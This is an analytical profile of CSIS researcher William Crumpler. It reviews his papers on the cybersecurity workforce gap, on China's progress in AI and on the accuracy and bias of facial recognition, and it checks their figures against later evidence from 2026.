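# William Crumpler: his career at CSIS and his work on cybersecurity, Chinese AI and facial recognition

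## Education, posts at CSIS and the 2019 cybersecurity workforce paper

William Crumpler trained as a materials scientist and became a technology policy researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, D.C. From 2019 to 2021, he published work there on cybersecurity, facial recognition and China's progress in artificial intelligence (AI), most of it written with senior colleagues.

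### CSIS and its technology program

David M. Abshire and Admiral Arleigh Burke founded CSIS in 1962. By 2019 it had more than 220 full-time staff, according to the institutional profile in Carter and Crumpler's *Smart Money on Chinese Advances in AI* (2019). It is a bipartisan nonprofit whose scholars write on defense, foreign regions, energy, trade and technology, mostly for people in government. CSIS takes no policy positions of its own, and its publications carry a notice that the views are the authors', so the positions Crumpler took there are his and his co-authors'.

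He worked in what CSIS now calls the Strategic Technologies Program. The program studies digital governance (cybersecurity, privacy and surveillance), digital infrastructure such as data centers, and newer fields such as quantum computing and space commerce (CSIS, 2025).

The program had two names while Crumpler was there. His 2019 and 2020 pieces place him in the Technology Policy Program, and his 2021 reports in the Strategic Technologies Program. Bordelon (2020), in *Experts pan new White House ‘strategy’ on emerging tech*, still used the older name on October 15, 2020, when quoting the director of the "technology-policy program" at CSIS. CSIS therefore probably changed the name in late 2020 or in 2021, though one lower-case phrase in a news story is weak evidence for the month. Later CSIS announcements use the new name even for the early years.

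Crumpler held two junior posts, first as a research assistant and then as a research associate. On a CSIS staff list for the program from after his time there, the research assistant, who also coordinates the program, comes last among the resident staff, after the director, the deputy director and an associate fellow. Research assistants commonly gather material for senior scholars, but Crumpler also co-wrote two reports and published two essays under his name alone while he was an assistant.

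The director in those years was James Andrew Lewis, who had run the program since 2002, according to CSIS (2023), and handed it over to Matt Pearl in January 2025. Lewis came to CSIS from government, where he had been a diplomat and a member of the Senior Executive Service, the top level of the US civil service. He had drafted rules on encryption, satellite imaging and technology exports. According to CSIS's *James Andrew Lewis*, he also helped create the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among states on controlling exports of arms and of civilian technology with military uses. He is now a non-resident adviser at CSIS and, according to ITIF's *James A. Lewis*, a distinguished fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis. Crumpler wrote four of his seven known CSIS publications with Lewis, and none of the four includes a breakdown of who wrote which part.

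### Crumpler's path

Crumpler holds a BS in materials science and engineering from North Carolina State University. In 2015 he was one of two students there to win a Barry M. Goldwater Scholarship, a national award for undergraduate research in science, mathematics and engineering. Technician, the student newspaper, reported that he won it for work on nanoparticles. He grew and coated tiny gold rods and learned to adjust their size and shape afterwards. The rods give off heat under light, and Crumpler told the paper that attaching them to cancer cells might make it possible to burn the cancer away. He had also spent a summer in a German laboratory and tested materials for Undercover Colors, a startup that was developing a nail polish to detect date rape drugs. This report identifies the student as the CSIS researcher only because they share a name, a degree and a university.

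By September 2019 he was a research assistant at CSIS. According to his biography in the report with Carter, he worked on the governance of emerging technologies, national and international cybersecurity policy, and innovation in the digital economy. He had the same title when he wrote his 2020 essays. The Greek journalism organization iMEdD republished both essays on October 27, 2020. Its author page, iMEdD Lab's *William Crumpler*, lists him as a research associate, but its undated biography may be later than the essays.

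The earliest firm date for Crumpler's higher post, research associate, is 2021, when CSIS's *Questions about Facial Recognition* described him as holding it. *Facial Recognition Technology*, a CSIS report from later that year, says he "was" a research associate. An online policy library posted that report on October 4, 2021, so he had left by then. CSIS now lists him as "Former Research Associate". None of these sources covers his work between 2015 and 2019 or names a post after CSIS.

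CSIS published at least seven pieces with his name on them:

- 2019: *The Cybersecurity Workforce Gap*, with Lewis
- September 2019: *Smart Money on Chinese Advances in AI*, with William A. Carter, then the program's deputy director
- 2020: *How Accurate are Facial Recognition Systems – and Why Does It Matter?*, alone
- By October 2020: *The Problem of Bias in Facial Recognition*, alone
- 2021: *Questions about Facial Recognition*, with Lewis
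- Undated, but *Questions* announces a report on its subject: *How Does Facial Recognition Work?*, with Lewis
- By October 2021: *Facial Recognition Technology: Responsible Use Principles and the Legislative Landscape*, with Lewis

### The Cybersecurity Workforce Gap

Crumpler and Lewis argued that American employers could not find enough people to defend their networks because schools and colleges were producing the wrong kind of graduates. CSIS paid for the work from its general funds, without an outside sponsor.

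The CSIS paper opens with a CSIS survey of IT decision-makers in eight countries, in which 82 percent reported a shortage of cybersecurity skills and 71 percent believed the shortage did direct and measurable damage to their organizations. For the United States, Crumpler and Lewis cite CyberSeek, a project that tracks the security job market with funding from the government's National Initiative for Cybersecurity Education (NICE). CyberSeek put the shortfall at almost 314,000 people in January 2019, when 716,000 were working in the field, or about 44 unfilled jobs for every 100 filled ones. Job postings also suggested that the number of unfilled jobs had grown by more than half since 2015.

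A job posting shows that an employer wants to hire someone on the advertised terms, whether or not those terms are reasonable. If a company offers too little, or asks for years of experience in a junior role, the post stays open and the apparent shortfall grows, even if plenty of capable people are looking for work. One way to tell a shortage of workers from a shortage of decent offers is to look at pay, which should rise quickly where workers are scarce, but Crumpler and Lewis do not do this. The survey is weak for a different reason, because employers pay to train new staff and so have a strong incentive to say that someone else should have trained them first.

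The figures also describe the job market of early 2019, so they do not show whether the shortage persists in 2026 or how AI has since changed entry-level security work.

Crumpler and Lewis concede that employers were short of people in almost every security role, but write that employers "do not want more compliance officers or cybersecurity policy planners." Compliance staff check that an organization follows the rules it is subject to. Crumpler and Lewis think this does less for security than the work of people who can design secure systems, build defensive tools and find hidden flaws in software, who were especially scarce. These include penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

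Earlier CSIS work provides some of the support for this. A 2010 CSIS report drew on interviews to estimate that the United States had about 1,000 security specialists with the most advanced skills and needed 10,000 to 30,000. In 2016, IT professionals told CSIS that the hardest skills to find were detecting intrusions, writing secure software and mitigating attacks. In a 2018 survey of California businesses, over a third reported that candidates for jobs assessing vulnerabilities lacked the necessary technology skills, and half said the same of candidates for jobs supporting defensive infrastructure.

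The 2010 estimate implies that the country was missing at most 29,000 specialists, less than a tenth of the later shortfall of 314,000. Demand surely grew in the nine years between the two figures, but unless the shortage of specialists grew more than fivefold, most of the open posts in 2019 were for other workers. One can consistently hold that a small group of experts matters more than everyone else combined, but then the larger figure does little to support the argument. Crumpler and Lewis need a count of vacancies by role, which they do not provide.

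According to the paper, graduates were unsuited to the technical jobs mainly because they lacked the fundamentals: how computers, networks and operating systems work internally, how to write secure code, and how attackers commonly break in. They also lacked practice, having learned mostly from books. Most of the evidence is again employers' opinions. In a 2016 CSIS survey, only 23 percent of respondents believed that education programs fully prepared students for the industry. ISACA, a professional association, found in 2018 that 61 percent of organizations considered fewer than half of their applicants qualified.

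A 2016 study of university courses is stronger evidence because it looked at what students had to take. Of the country's 36 top computer science programs, one required a cybersecurity course for graduation, and three of the top ten offered none. A strong computer science graduate could therefore leave college knowing nothing about security. But the study does not show that cybersecurity degrees focus too heavily on policy and audits, which is the claim Crumpler and Lewis most need to support. They say only that many programs "appear" to do so.

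A third complaint concerns communication, teamwork and problem-solving. Seventy percent of the IT decision-makers in CSIS's survey found communication skills scarce among cybersecurity graduates. In another survey, by the security company Tripwire, every respondent called soft skills important when hiring for a security team, but only 21 percent ranked them above technical skills.

For remedies, Crumpler and Lewis turn to three programs that security practitioners had repeatedly recommended to them.

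The UK Cyber Retraining Academy was a ten-week course that the British government funded and developed with the SANS Institute, a security training company. It took people with high aptitude and no formal background in cybersecurity. They began with hardware, data structures, networks and operating systems, then learned to handle incidents, exploit weaknesses and trace intruders. Teaching was three-quarters theory at the start and entirely practical by the end, with long laboratory sessions and a "capture-the-flag" contest of hacking challenges. The academy reported that all its graduates found jobs in the industry, and that former bartenders, journalists and psychiatrists went to employers such as Airbus, Huawei and NATO.

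That is an impressive record, but only two classes had graduated, and the academy had picked its students for talent. Without a comparison group, we cannot tell how much the course added. A better sign is that every company involved with the first class sponsored the second after seeing the graduates at work.

The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security set standards for American colleges that teach cybersecurity, and more than 230 colleges had met them by 2019. Most held the ordinary designation in cyber defense (CAE-CD). Twenty held the more demanding designation in cyber operations (CAE-CO), which the NSA created in 2012 after finding that graduates of the existing schools lacked the technical skill it needed.

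Crumpler and Lewis say that most vulnerabilities and most attacks occur at the level of low-level programming, meaning languages such as C and assembly that work close to the hardware. CAE-CO schools had to teach it and set assignments in which students attacked vulnerable systems, while low-level programming was optional for CAE-CD schools. This difference in actual requirements supports the paper's complaint about fundamentals better than any of the surveys do.

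The evidence for CAE-CO's results is weaker. Crumpler and Lewis cite a federal task force that said in 2012 that only these schools could assure employers of their graduates' practical skills. The NSA created the designation that same year, so the task force can hardly have been judging how graduates performed at work. The paper also recommends raising all the schools to the CAE-CO standard, which the NSA designed around specialized offensive operations for national security. A hospital or a regional bank might well want graduates with a different balance of skills.

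The US Cyber Challenge, which DHS supports, runs online contests called Cyber Quests and invites strong performers to week-long camps. It awards points for skills that belong to particular security roles, so an employer could in principle use a contestant's profile to judge readiness for a given job. The scoring builds on the work of the same 2012 task force, which identified ten critical roles, and of a later project that worked out what people in five of them must be able to do. The paper reports that hundreds of people have attended the camps since 2010 and thousands have taken part in the online contests, but not whether employers used the profiles this way or whether high scorers went on to do the job well. Elsewhere it cites the Cyber Challenge as an authority on the value of hands-on training, although the Cyber Challenge itself provides such training.

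Crumpler and Lewis base their recommendations on these models. They want the NSA and DHS to raise standards for CAE-CD schools, and NICE to set common performance measures for the competitions so that scores can be compared across them. They also want the government to support short retraining courses like Britain's, and colleges to teach the fundamentals, build contests and lab work into their courses, and assign more team projects and writing.

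Crumpler and Lewis also advise employers to explain their needs to local colleges, hire people from unusual backgrounds and retrain existing staff. This is perhaps the most useful advice in the paper, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's diagnosis. If ten weeks can turn a talented bartender into a security practitioner, then some of the gap exists because employers would never have interviewed the bartender, and better degrees will not close that part.

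## The 2019 report on China's progress in AI

In September 2019 Crumpler and William A. Carter published *Smart Money on Chinese Advances in AI*. Many people in Washington feared that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, and Carter and Crumpler thought some of them were proposing drastic measures without finding out how good Chinese AI was. They concluded that the United States still led but that China was catching up quickly. They thought Americans would gain more by building up their own AI industry than by holding back China's.

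### Method and funding

Carter and Crumpler combined public data on research, startups and the use of AI with interviews. They describe four trips to China over 18 months to visit facilities and talk to engineers, investors, officials and company leaders. They do not say who traveled, so it is unclear whether Crumpler went. CSIS credits Carter but not Crumpler for the series to which the report belongs, which suggests that Carter led the project.

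There was good reason for the 2019 report to go beyond published statistics, because it found that Chinese experts tended to embellish their country's achievements and foreign competitors tended to dismiss them. Interviews can carry the same biases. The Chinese facial recognition companies interviewed all praised their own technology, and many said privately that the rest of the Chinese industry was behind.

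Six organizations gave general support to the series: the Semiconductor Industry Association, Microsoft, the US Chamber of Commerce, the Japan External Trade Organization, the General Electric Foundation and the Smith Richardson Foundation. American chipmakers sell to Chinese customers, and Microsoft had an AI research center in China, so at least two of the funders stood to lose from broad controls on trade with China. The report argues against such controls. The funders' interests are relevant to the recommendations, but they do not make the argument wrong, and nothing suggests that the funders shaped it.

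### China's plan and its four goals

China's State Council published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the world's most advanced AI by 2020, produce leading research results by 2025 and be the world leader by 2030.

Chinese officials told Carter and Crumpler that the plan signaled the Communist Party's priorities rather than giving orders. Companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent had grown up outside the state sector, and much of the public money came from city governments whose officials were competing for promotion. Carter and Crumpler's sources had some incentive to say this while Washington was complaining about Chinese subsidies. Still, the industry was attracting heavy investment well before 2017, which fits their account.

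Carter and Crumpler sort the plan's aims into four goals and judge each separately.

The first goal is to make China the center of fundamental AI research. The report puts the United States ahead in this area, with the gap closing fast. China had published more AI papers than the United States for years, but in 2018 it scored 236 on a rating based on citations, compared with 465 for the United States. Other measures were much closer. At the 2018 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Chinese researchers had 265 papers accepted and Americans 268, although the Chinese had submitted 30 percent more.

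A shortage of talent was the bigger problem. The Chinese government estimated that China had more than 18,000 AI specialists and the United States more than 28,000, and that China had only a fifth as many of the most elite specialists. China was training plenty of talented people but losing them. A quarter of the authors at NeurIPS 2018, a leading AI conference, were born in China, but fewer than a third of them worked or studied there, and 60 percent were at American companies or universities. One Chinese expert who had stayed in America said that the best researchers could get funding anywhere, without having to worry about air quality, schools or intellectual freedom.

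The second goal is to lead in applied research and products. Carter and Crumpler thought Chinese companies were quick to put AI to use but still behind technically. Baidu's self-driving cars had driven just over a million miles in total, while Google's Waymo drove more than that every month. In facial recognition, interviewees generally placed American companies ahead, although Chinese developers were already among the leaders in US government tests.

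Their evidence on patents contains a mistake. China accounted for 37.1 percent of the world's AI patent applications and the United States for 24.8 percent, but Carter and Crumpler discount the Chinese lead because "only 37 percent" of Chinese patents last beyond five years, against 85.6 percent of American ones. The 2018 Bloomberg story they cite, as printed in Macau Daily Times, gives 37 percent as the share of Chinese invention patents that their owners had *discarded*, so about 63 percent survived. TechNode's summary of the story, *China Claims More Patents Than Any Country* (2018), gives the same figure for discarded patents.

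So the American lead on this measure was about 23 percentage points, not 49. The figures also cover patents in every field, so they are only a rough guide to AI. Carter and Crumpler can still point out that only 23 percent of Chinese applications claimed a new invention. The rest were for designs and minor improvements, which owners abandoned far more often. Within five years, 61 percent of the minor-improvement patents and over 91 percent of the design patents had lapsed. Their conclusion that Chinese patents were weaker on average is probably still right, but they had much less evidence for it than they thought.

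The third goal is a domestic AI industry that dominates world markets. Chinese AI startups raised $4.9 billion in 2017, more than the $4.4 billion raised by American ones, but they did so in only 19 deals, compared with 155 in the United States. The Chinese deals averaged roughly $260 million and the American ones $28 million, so two or three fewer Chinese deals would have put American startups ahead. In the first half of 2018, Chinese startups raised less than a third as much as American ones. Carter and Crumpler saw signs of a bubble, with more than 90 percent of funded startups losing money.

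Chinese companies were not dominating markets abroad either. Less than 7 percent of visitors to Baidu's search site came from outside China, while 73 percent of Google's came from outside the United States. Carter and Crumpler thought this would hold back Chinese AI as well as sales, because companies with only Chinese users have little data to build products for anyone else.

China looked weakest on the fourth goal, the use of AI in traditional industries, which Carter and Crumpler considered perhaps the most important part of the strategy. A factory has to record what its machines are doing before software can predict when they will break down, and nearly 90 percent of Chinese manufacturers in one survey were still in the early stages of digitization. By one estimate, American industries were 3.7 times as digitized as Chinese ones. Chinese businesses and government departments were forecast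 to spend $23 billion on software in 2018, compared with $295 billion for American organizations. China also released little public data and restricted detailed maps, which self-driving cars need.

### How much China was spending

According to Carter and Crumpler, "even a small sample" of Chinese investment in AI research and development exceeds all US government spending in the field. They put the US total at under $5 billion for 2019 and compare it with $15 billion from Shanghai, $16 billion from Tianjin, $5 billion from one province and $2 billion for an innovation area in Beijing.

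However, the two cities were spreading their money over ten years. Shanghai's share comes to $1.5 billion a year and Tianjin's to $1.6 billion. Together that is $3.1 billion a year, about three-fifths of the $5 billion ceiling for the US government, although the cities seem to outspend it six times over if the figures are compared as printed.

The remaining $7 billion might still support the claim, but Carter and Crumpler do not give the period it covers. The province and Beijing would have to spend all of it in under four years to bring the Chinese sample up to $5 billion a year. Spending it over ten years would raise the annual total only to $3.8 billion.

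The American figure is uncertain too. It includes a $2 billion program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and if that money was spread over several years, the annual total was lower. Elsewhere in the report, Carter and Crumpler put federal spending at $3–5 billion. The two cities' total is slightly higher than the bottom of that range, but Carter and Crumpler say their claim holds "even by the most generous estimates" of US spending, and the cities' total is lower than those estimates. China's government may well have been spending more overall, since the country has many other cities and provinces, but the sample is not enough to show that.

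### Openness or controls

Carter and Crumpler's main policy claim is that AI "is not zero-sum", meaning that a Chinese advance need not be an American loss. Their best evidence is that nearly 80 percent of graduate students in American computer science programs came from abroad, and more than a third came from China. Investment also linked the two countries' companies. In 2017, Chinese firms backed 31 deals with American startups, and American firms backed 20 in China.

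They therefore wanted the government to spend much more on AI, including on infrastructure and help for traditional industries. They also wanted it to stop cutting research and education budgets and to keep admitting skilled foreigners. They complained that Washington had put far more effort into two laws that limited Chinese investment in American technology and exports of that technology to China. They did not want to ignore theft of intellectual property, and they accepted "reasonable steps" to keep unique technologies with direct military applications from potential adversaries.

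Supporters of broader controls doubt that anyone can draw the line there. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a CSIS analysis of the later American controls on advanced chips, explains why. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to make the best commercial AI available to the armed forces. If it works, a chip sold to a Chinese internet company can end up serving the military, and a rule that blocks only military buyers will fail. In comments published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023), one of its experts argued for controls on the grounds that advanced chips train the most powerful AI systems, so the United States has to keep its edge in them if it is to lead.

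In *Ngor Luong Testimony*, Luong (2024) recommended limits on American investment that helps China develop military AI, because investors bring intangible benefits as well as capital. Luong wanted the government to scope these limits carefully, which is fairly close to what Carter and Crumpler had in mind. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a comment to the Commerce Department from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), takes a harder view, describing the rivalry as a race for "military and economic supremacy".

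Carter and Crumpler do not really answer this. Trade and joint research can make both countries richer and still leave the United States less secure, because military strength is relative. Their examples of mutual benefit are all commercial or academic. Advanced chips are also hard to fit into their exception, because they have no "direct" military application until someone uses them for a military purpose.

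The report's case for openness to foreign talent is much stronger, and it does not depend on the claim about zero-sum competition. A gifted Chinese researcher who settles in California adds to American AI and is no longer available to a laboratory in Beijing, so even someone who cares only about beating China should want that researcher to stay.

Controls also have drawbacks. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, on the rules of 2022 to 2024, describes how regulators repeatedly underestimated China's ability to work around technical limits, for example by using large numbers of weaker chips. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, warns that newer proposals to restrict exports of AI systems and remote access to chips would probably also slow innovation in the United States.

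### The forecast, seen from 2026

Carter and Crumpler wrote that "the smart money is on continuing Chinese advances in AI." They thought China was unlikely to reach parity by 2020 but called leadership by 2030 "possible, if not a given". CSIS was more cautious in its summary of the report, writing that China could become *a* world-leading AI power "in the coming decades". The forecast of continued progress was right, but the one about leadership is harder to disprove because almost any outcome is compatible with "possible".

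On December 3, 2026, the best Chinese model with downloadable weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone can use to run it) was about three months behind the best closed model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China led among models that anyone can download.

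Measuring the gap on any single date can mislead. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the gap grew only because a month passed. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. The comparison also leaves out private models on both sides, and it does not strictly compare countries, because a closed Chinese model might be less far behind. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that at its October launch Kimi outscored three leading American models on another Artificial Analysis index and trailed only Claude Opus 5.5.

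China is close behind the United States but has not taken the lead, and it may be this close partly because of American models. Chinese developers use distillation, training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) describes how this could undercut the chip controls. Distillation can help a developer follow quickly, but the developer would need something else to take the lead.

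Model scores also don't measure the spread of AI across industry, the goal on which Carter and Crumpler found China weakest. Chan (2026) said in congressional testimony (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*) that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a practical tool and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. On that view, China could stay three months behind on benchmarks and still get what it wants if its factories and hospitals put AI to better use. An article in the China Leadership Monitor finds significant barriers to spreading AI across Chinese industry, much as Carter and Crumpler did.

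The distribution of AI talent has become less favorable to the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed up on a sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019 and found that the United States had largely kept the top Chinese researchers it already had. Seven of the 11 researchers Meta named for its superintelligence laboratory in 2025 were born in China, according to The New York Times' *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). But the Carnegie Endowment also found signs, in limited data, that a growing number of talented researchers now stay in China from the start.

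*DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Johnston and Zegart, 2026) found that 70.3 percent of contributors to the Chinese company DeepSeek's research who had moved between countries ended up in China. A high figure is to be expected among people who worked on a Chinese company's papers, so it is weak evidence about Chinese researchers in general. But some with American training did go back. Carter and Crumpler had warned that visa restrictions could do more than China's own recruitment programs to help it keep its experts. The Carnegie finding fits that warning, though better jobs in China could explain it equally well.

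U.S. chip controls now go far beyond the narrow restrictions the 2019 report recommended. Washington has expanded them since October 2022, and a new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule applies worldwide, whether or not the customer has military ties. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says it is meant to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the existing restrictions by renting American chips in third countries.

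The rule makes it harder to judge whether the older controls worked. China stayed within a few months of the lead despite four years of restrictions, but its companies could rent abroad much of what they could not import. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. If Moonshot is right, access to chips matters a great deal to Carter and Crumpler's forecast for 2030, which they based on China's rate of growth in 2019.

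## The 2020 essays on facial recognition accuracy and bias

The two short essays Crumpler wrote alone in 2020 for CSIS's technology blog are the best guide to his own views. In the first, he argued that facial recognition software was improving so quickly that lawmakers should write rules for future systems. In the second, he applied the same reasoning to racial and other bias. Most of his evidence comes from tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency.

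### What "accurate" means

Facial recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers, compares two lists and produces a similarity score. The system's owner sets a threshold, and the software reports a match if the score reaches it. Verification compares a face with one stored photo, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Identification searches a database for a match to an unknown face.

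A false positive is a match to the wrong person. A false negative, or miss, is a failure to report the right one. If a phone misses its owner, the owner can try again, but a false positive lets a stranger in. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) points out that a false positive in a search for visa fraud could lead to a false accusation or even deportation. Raising the threshold for a match reduces false positives but increases misses, so an accuracy figure means little unless the threshold is also given.

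Database searches are also much harder than verification because each search makes so many comparisons. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) gives an example with 12 million people and 26.1 million photos. To return a false positive in only one in 400 searches for people who are not in that database, the software can wrongly match only about one in 10 billion pairs of photos.

### Crumpler's figures and his correction

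Crumpler's main statistic is the fall in the best identification algorithm's error rate, from 4.1 percent in 2014 to 0.08 percent in 2020. According to his footnote, the algorithms searched mugshots of 1.6 million people, and an error meant the right person did not come first in the results. The tests used no match threshold, so the figure does not measure false positives.

Crumpler originally wrote in the essay that accuracy had improved 27-fold since 2014. That figure was based on a comparison of misses at a threshold that allowed false positives in one of every 100 searches for people outside the database. He later replaced it, explaining in a note that it was accurate but that he found the first-place measure more indicative.

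Publishing the note was good practice, but the new figures imply a 51-fold improvement, almost twice the original one. The new first-place measure also suits investigators who look through every list of candidates, while the original measure suits a system that acts without human review. Much of the essay is about wrongly identified people, so Crumpler should have kept both measures.

A small part of the improvement may also come from NIST's removal of unusable test images, such as tattoos and faces on T-shirts, which lowered every algorithm's miss rate (NIST 2021). If NIST removed them between the two reports Crumpler compared, his comparison overstated the improvement, though probably not by much. In 2019 NIST estimated that such images added less than 0.2 percentage points to the miss rates of two leading algorithms.

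The threshold makes a far bigger difference. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka reported in February 2020 that the best algorithms missed 4 to 7 percent of people when searching a database of 12 million with false positives limited to one search in 1,000. Without a threshold, database size matters little. One leading algorithm's miss rate rose only from 0.26 to 0.31 percent as the database grew from 640,000 to 12 million people.

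Crumpler warned that near-perfect scores require ideal conditions. He cited an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC that failed on 0.1 percent of mugshots but 9.3 percent of "wild" photos, in which people may look away from the camera or stand in shadow. That error rate on wild photos was unusually high. In NIST's 2019 results for eight leading algorithms, another NEC algorithm missed 8.8 percent of wild photos, while the other seven missed between 3.3 and 5.1 percent.

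Facial recognition was even less accurate on video. In a 2017 NIST test, the best algorithm recognized 94.4 percent of passengers at a boarding gate, but accuracy at a sports venue ranged from 36 to 87 percent. Crumpler's footnotes show that both of the sports venue figures came from the same algorithm, with cameras in two different places. On the better camera, the median algorithm reached only 40 percent, so camera position mattered about as much as the choice of vendor. These results were three years old when Crumpler used them, and the software had improved a lot by then.

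Older photos also raise error rates. Crumpler writes that errors rose almost tenfold over 18 years for many "middle-tier" algorithms, but the six he averaged include leading ones from Microsoft and the Chinese company Yitu. With false positives limited to one search in 1,000, Yitu's miss rate rose from 1.2 percent for photos up to two years apart to 20.1 percent for photos 14 to 18 years apart. Without a score threshold, it rose only from 0.6 to 2.1 percent. The software usually still ranked the right person first, but with a score too low to count as a match.

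### The "99% certain" threshold

Crumpler's main example of a threshold contains a mistake. He reports that a group of algorithms missed 4.7 percent of people in wild photos when there was no threshold, and 35 percent when they could return a result only if "99% certain". His figures almost certainly come from NIST's 2019 table, where the eight algorithms average 4.7 and 34.7 percent. But NIST set each threshold so that one in 100 searches for people outside the database would produce a false positive, which is different from requiring the software to be 99 percent certain.

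Suppose police run 10,000 searches and only 100 of the people they are looking for are in the database. With a 35 percent miss rate, the software finds 65 of them. It also returns false positives in 1 percent of the other 9,900 searches, or 99. Of the 164 matches, 65 are right, or about 40 percent. If 5,000 of the people were in the database, about 98 percent of the matches would be right with the same software and threshold.

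Crumpler's broader point still holds. In about 30 percent of the searches, the software ranked the right person first but withheld the match because the score was too low. The share of matches lost this way depends heavily on the photos, however. On mugshots, the same limit on false positives raised the average miss rate only from about 0.6 to 1.8 percent.

### The ACLU's test of Amazon's software

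In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's software to search for members of Congress among 25,000 mugshots. The software wrongly matched 28 members, about 5 percent, and the ACLU argued that it was too inaccurate to use without a serious risk of abuse. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80 percent, although the company recommended 95 percent for police work. Amazon said that few if any of the false matches would have appeared at the higher setting.

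The 80 percent threshold is a score on Amazon's own scale, not the probability that a match is correct, and all 28 matches were wrong. If the ACLU searched for all 535 members of Congress, the software made more than 13 million comparisons and got only about one in 480,000 wrong, but about 5 percent of the searches produced a false match.

Amazon was right that a higher threshold would have removed some of the false matches, but Crumpler cites no repeat of the test at 95 percent, so we do not know how many. The test also could not measure how many real suspects police would miss at that setting, because it only used people who should not have matched anyone.

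The ACLU replied that, in practice, most users don't change the default threshold. In support, Crumpler cited an Oregon sheriff's office, an Amazon customer, which said in 2019 that it did not use thresholds at all. He concluded that operators doing sensitive work need training and oversight.

He was less worried about investigations in which the software only suggests candidates. In theory, he wrote, these should produce no more wrong matches than ordinary police work, because a person still makes the decision. I doubt this holds even in theory. A search through millions of faces picks out the strangers who look most like the suspect, which makes the reviewer's job harder. Grother and colleagues also cite evidence that people are often poor at this task. Crumpler does mention that reviewers may trust a candidate because the software gave it a high score.

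### Yitu and the American lead

Yitu's algorithms were the best in 2020 at both identification and verification, but Crumpler names the company only in his footnotes. In verification, Yitu missed 0.03 percent of visa photos at a threshold that allowed one false match in 10,000 comparisons. A year earlier, people interviewed for his report with Carter had generally put American companies ahead in facial recognition, a discrepancy Crumpler does not mention.

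Other Chinese companies besides Yitu also ranked highly. Seven of the top ten algorithms on NIST's overall verification leaderboard in August 2020 came from China, according to Biometric Update's *Rank One says latest NIST test results show its consistent face biometrics*. The American company Rank One complained that several prominent vendors had not submitted an algorithm for at least three years, so the leaderboard may have left out some strong competitors. NIST tests prototypes, and a company with a slightly worse algorithm could still sell a better product. But the NIST results are much better evidence of the algorithms' quality than the interviews are.

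### The essay on bias

In his second essay for CSIS, Crumpler mentions a well-known 2018 study in which software that guesses gender was wrong for 1 percent of white men and almost 35 percent of dark-skinned women. He notes that this software differs from facial recognition software, a distinction many people missed. He relies on the 2019 report by Grother and colleagues, who ran 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photos, for evidence on facial recognition.

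They found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates usually differed by less than a factor of three. In one set of high-quality photos, false positives were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people and least common among Eastern Europeans. The algorithms also wrongly matched women more often than men, and made more of these mistakes with the youngest and oldest people than with the middle-aged.

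The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, objected that such ratios can make small numbers look large. It pointed out that, outside Somalia, nearly all the comparisons between countries gave false match rates below 1 percent. That is somewhat reassuring for verification, where NIST reported the factors of 10 to 100. But a search compares one face with many others, so even a small rate can produce many false matches.

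*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides from a NIST scientist, gives the example of a database with 20,000 faces from one group and 80,000 from another. The software wrongly matches one in 100,000 pairs of faces in the smaller group and one in 10 million in the larger. If police run 1,000 searches for people from each group, they can expect 200 false positives in the smaller group and eight in the larger.

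Crumpler found two reasons for optimism in the NIST results. More accurate algorithms generally had smaller differences between groups, and some had "no discernible bias whatsoever", which he took to mean that developers could eliminate bias entirely. This goes further than NIST did. Grother and colleagues reported that some highly accurate identification algorithms had no detectable differences in false positives, a finding that didn't cover misses or verification. Price (2019), in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*, noted at the time that the identification tests used only one database of American mugshots.

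Crumpler thought training data was the most important cause of bias. If developers train their software on few faces from some group, it will be worse at telling members of that group apart. The best evidence is that several Chinese algorithms had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, while most other algorithms had high ones. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the agency's current page on the subject, also lists underrepresentation as a possible cause. But the explanation is plausible, not proven, because developers do not disclose their training data to NIST.

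Crumpler wanted governments to buy only from vendors that had passed an audit, including a check of their training data for bias. A regulator or accredited assessors could carry out the audit. He also suggested that NIST oversee public, representative datasets that any company could train on. He expected developers to resist audits because of the cost and the need to open their algorithms to outsiders.

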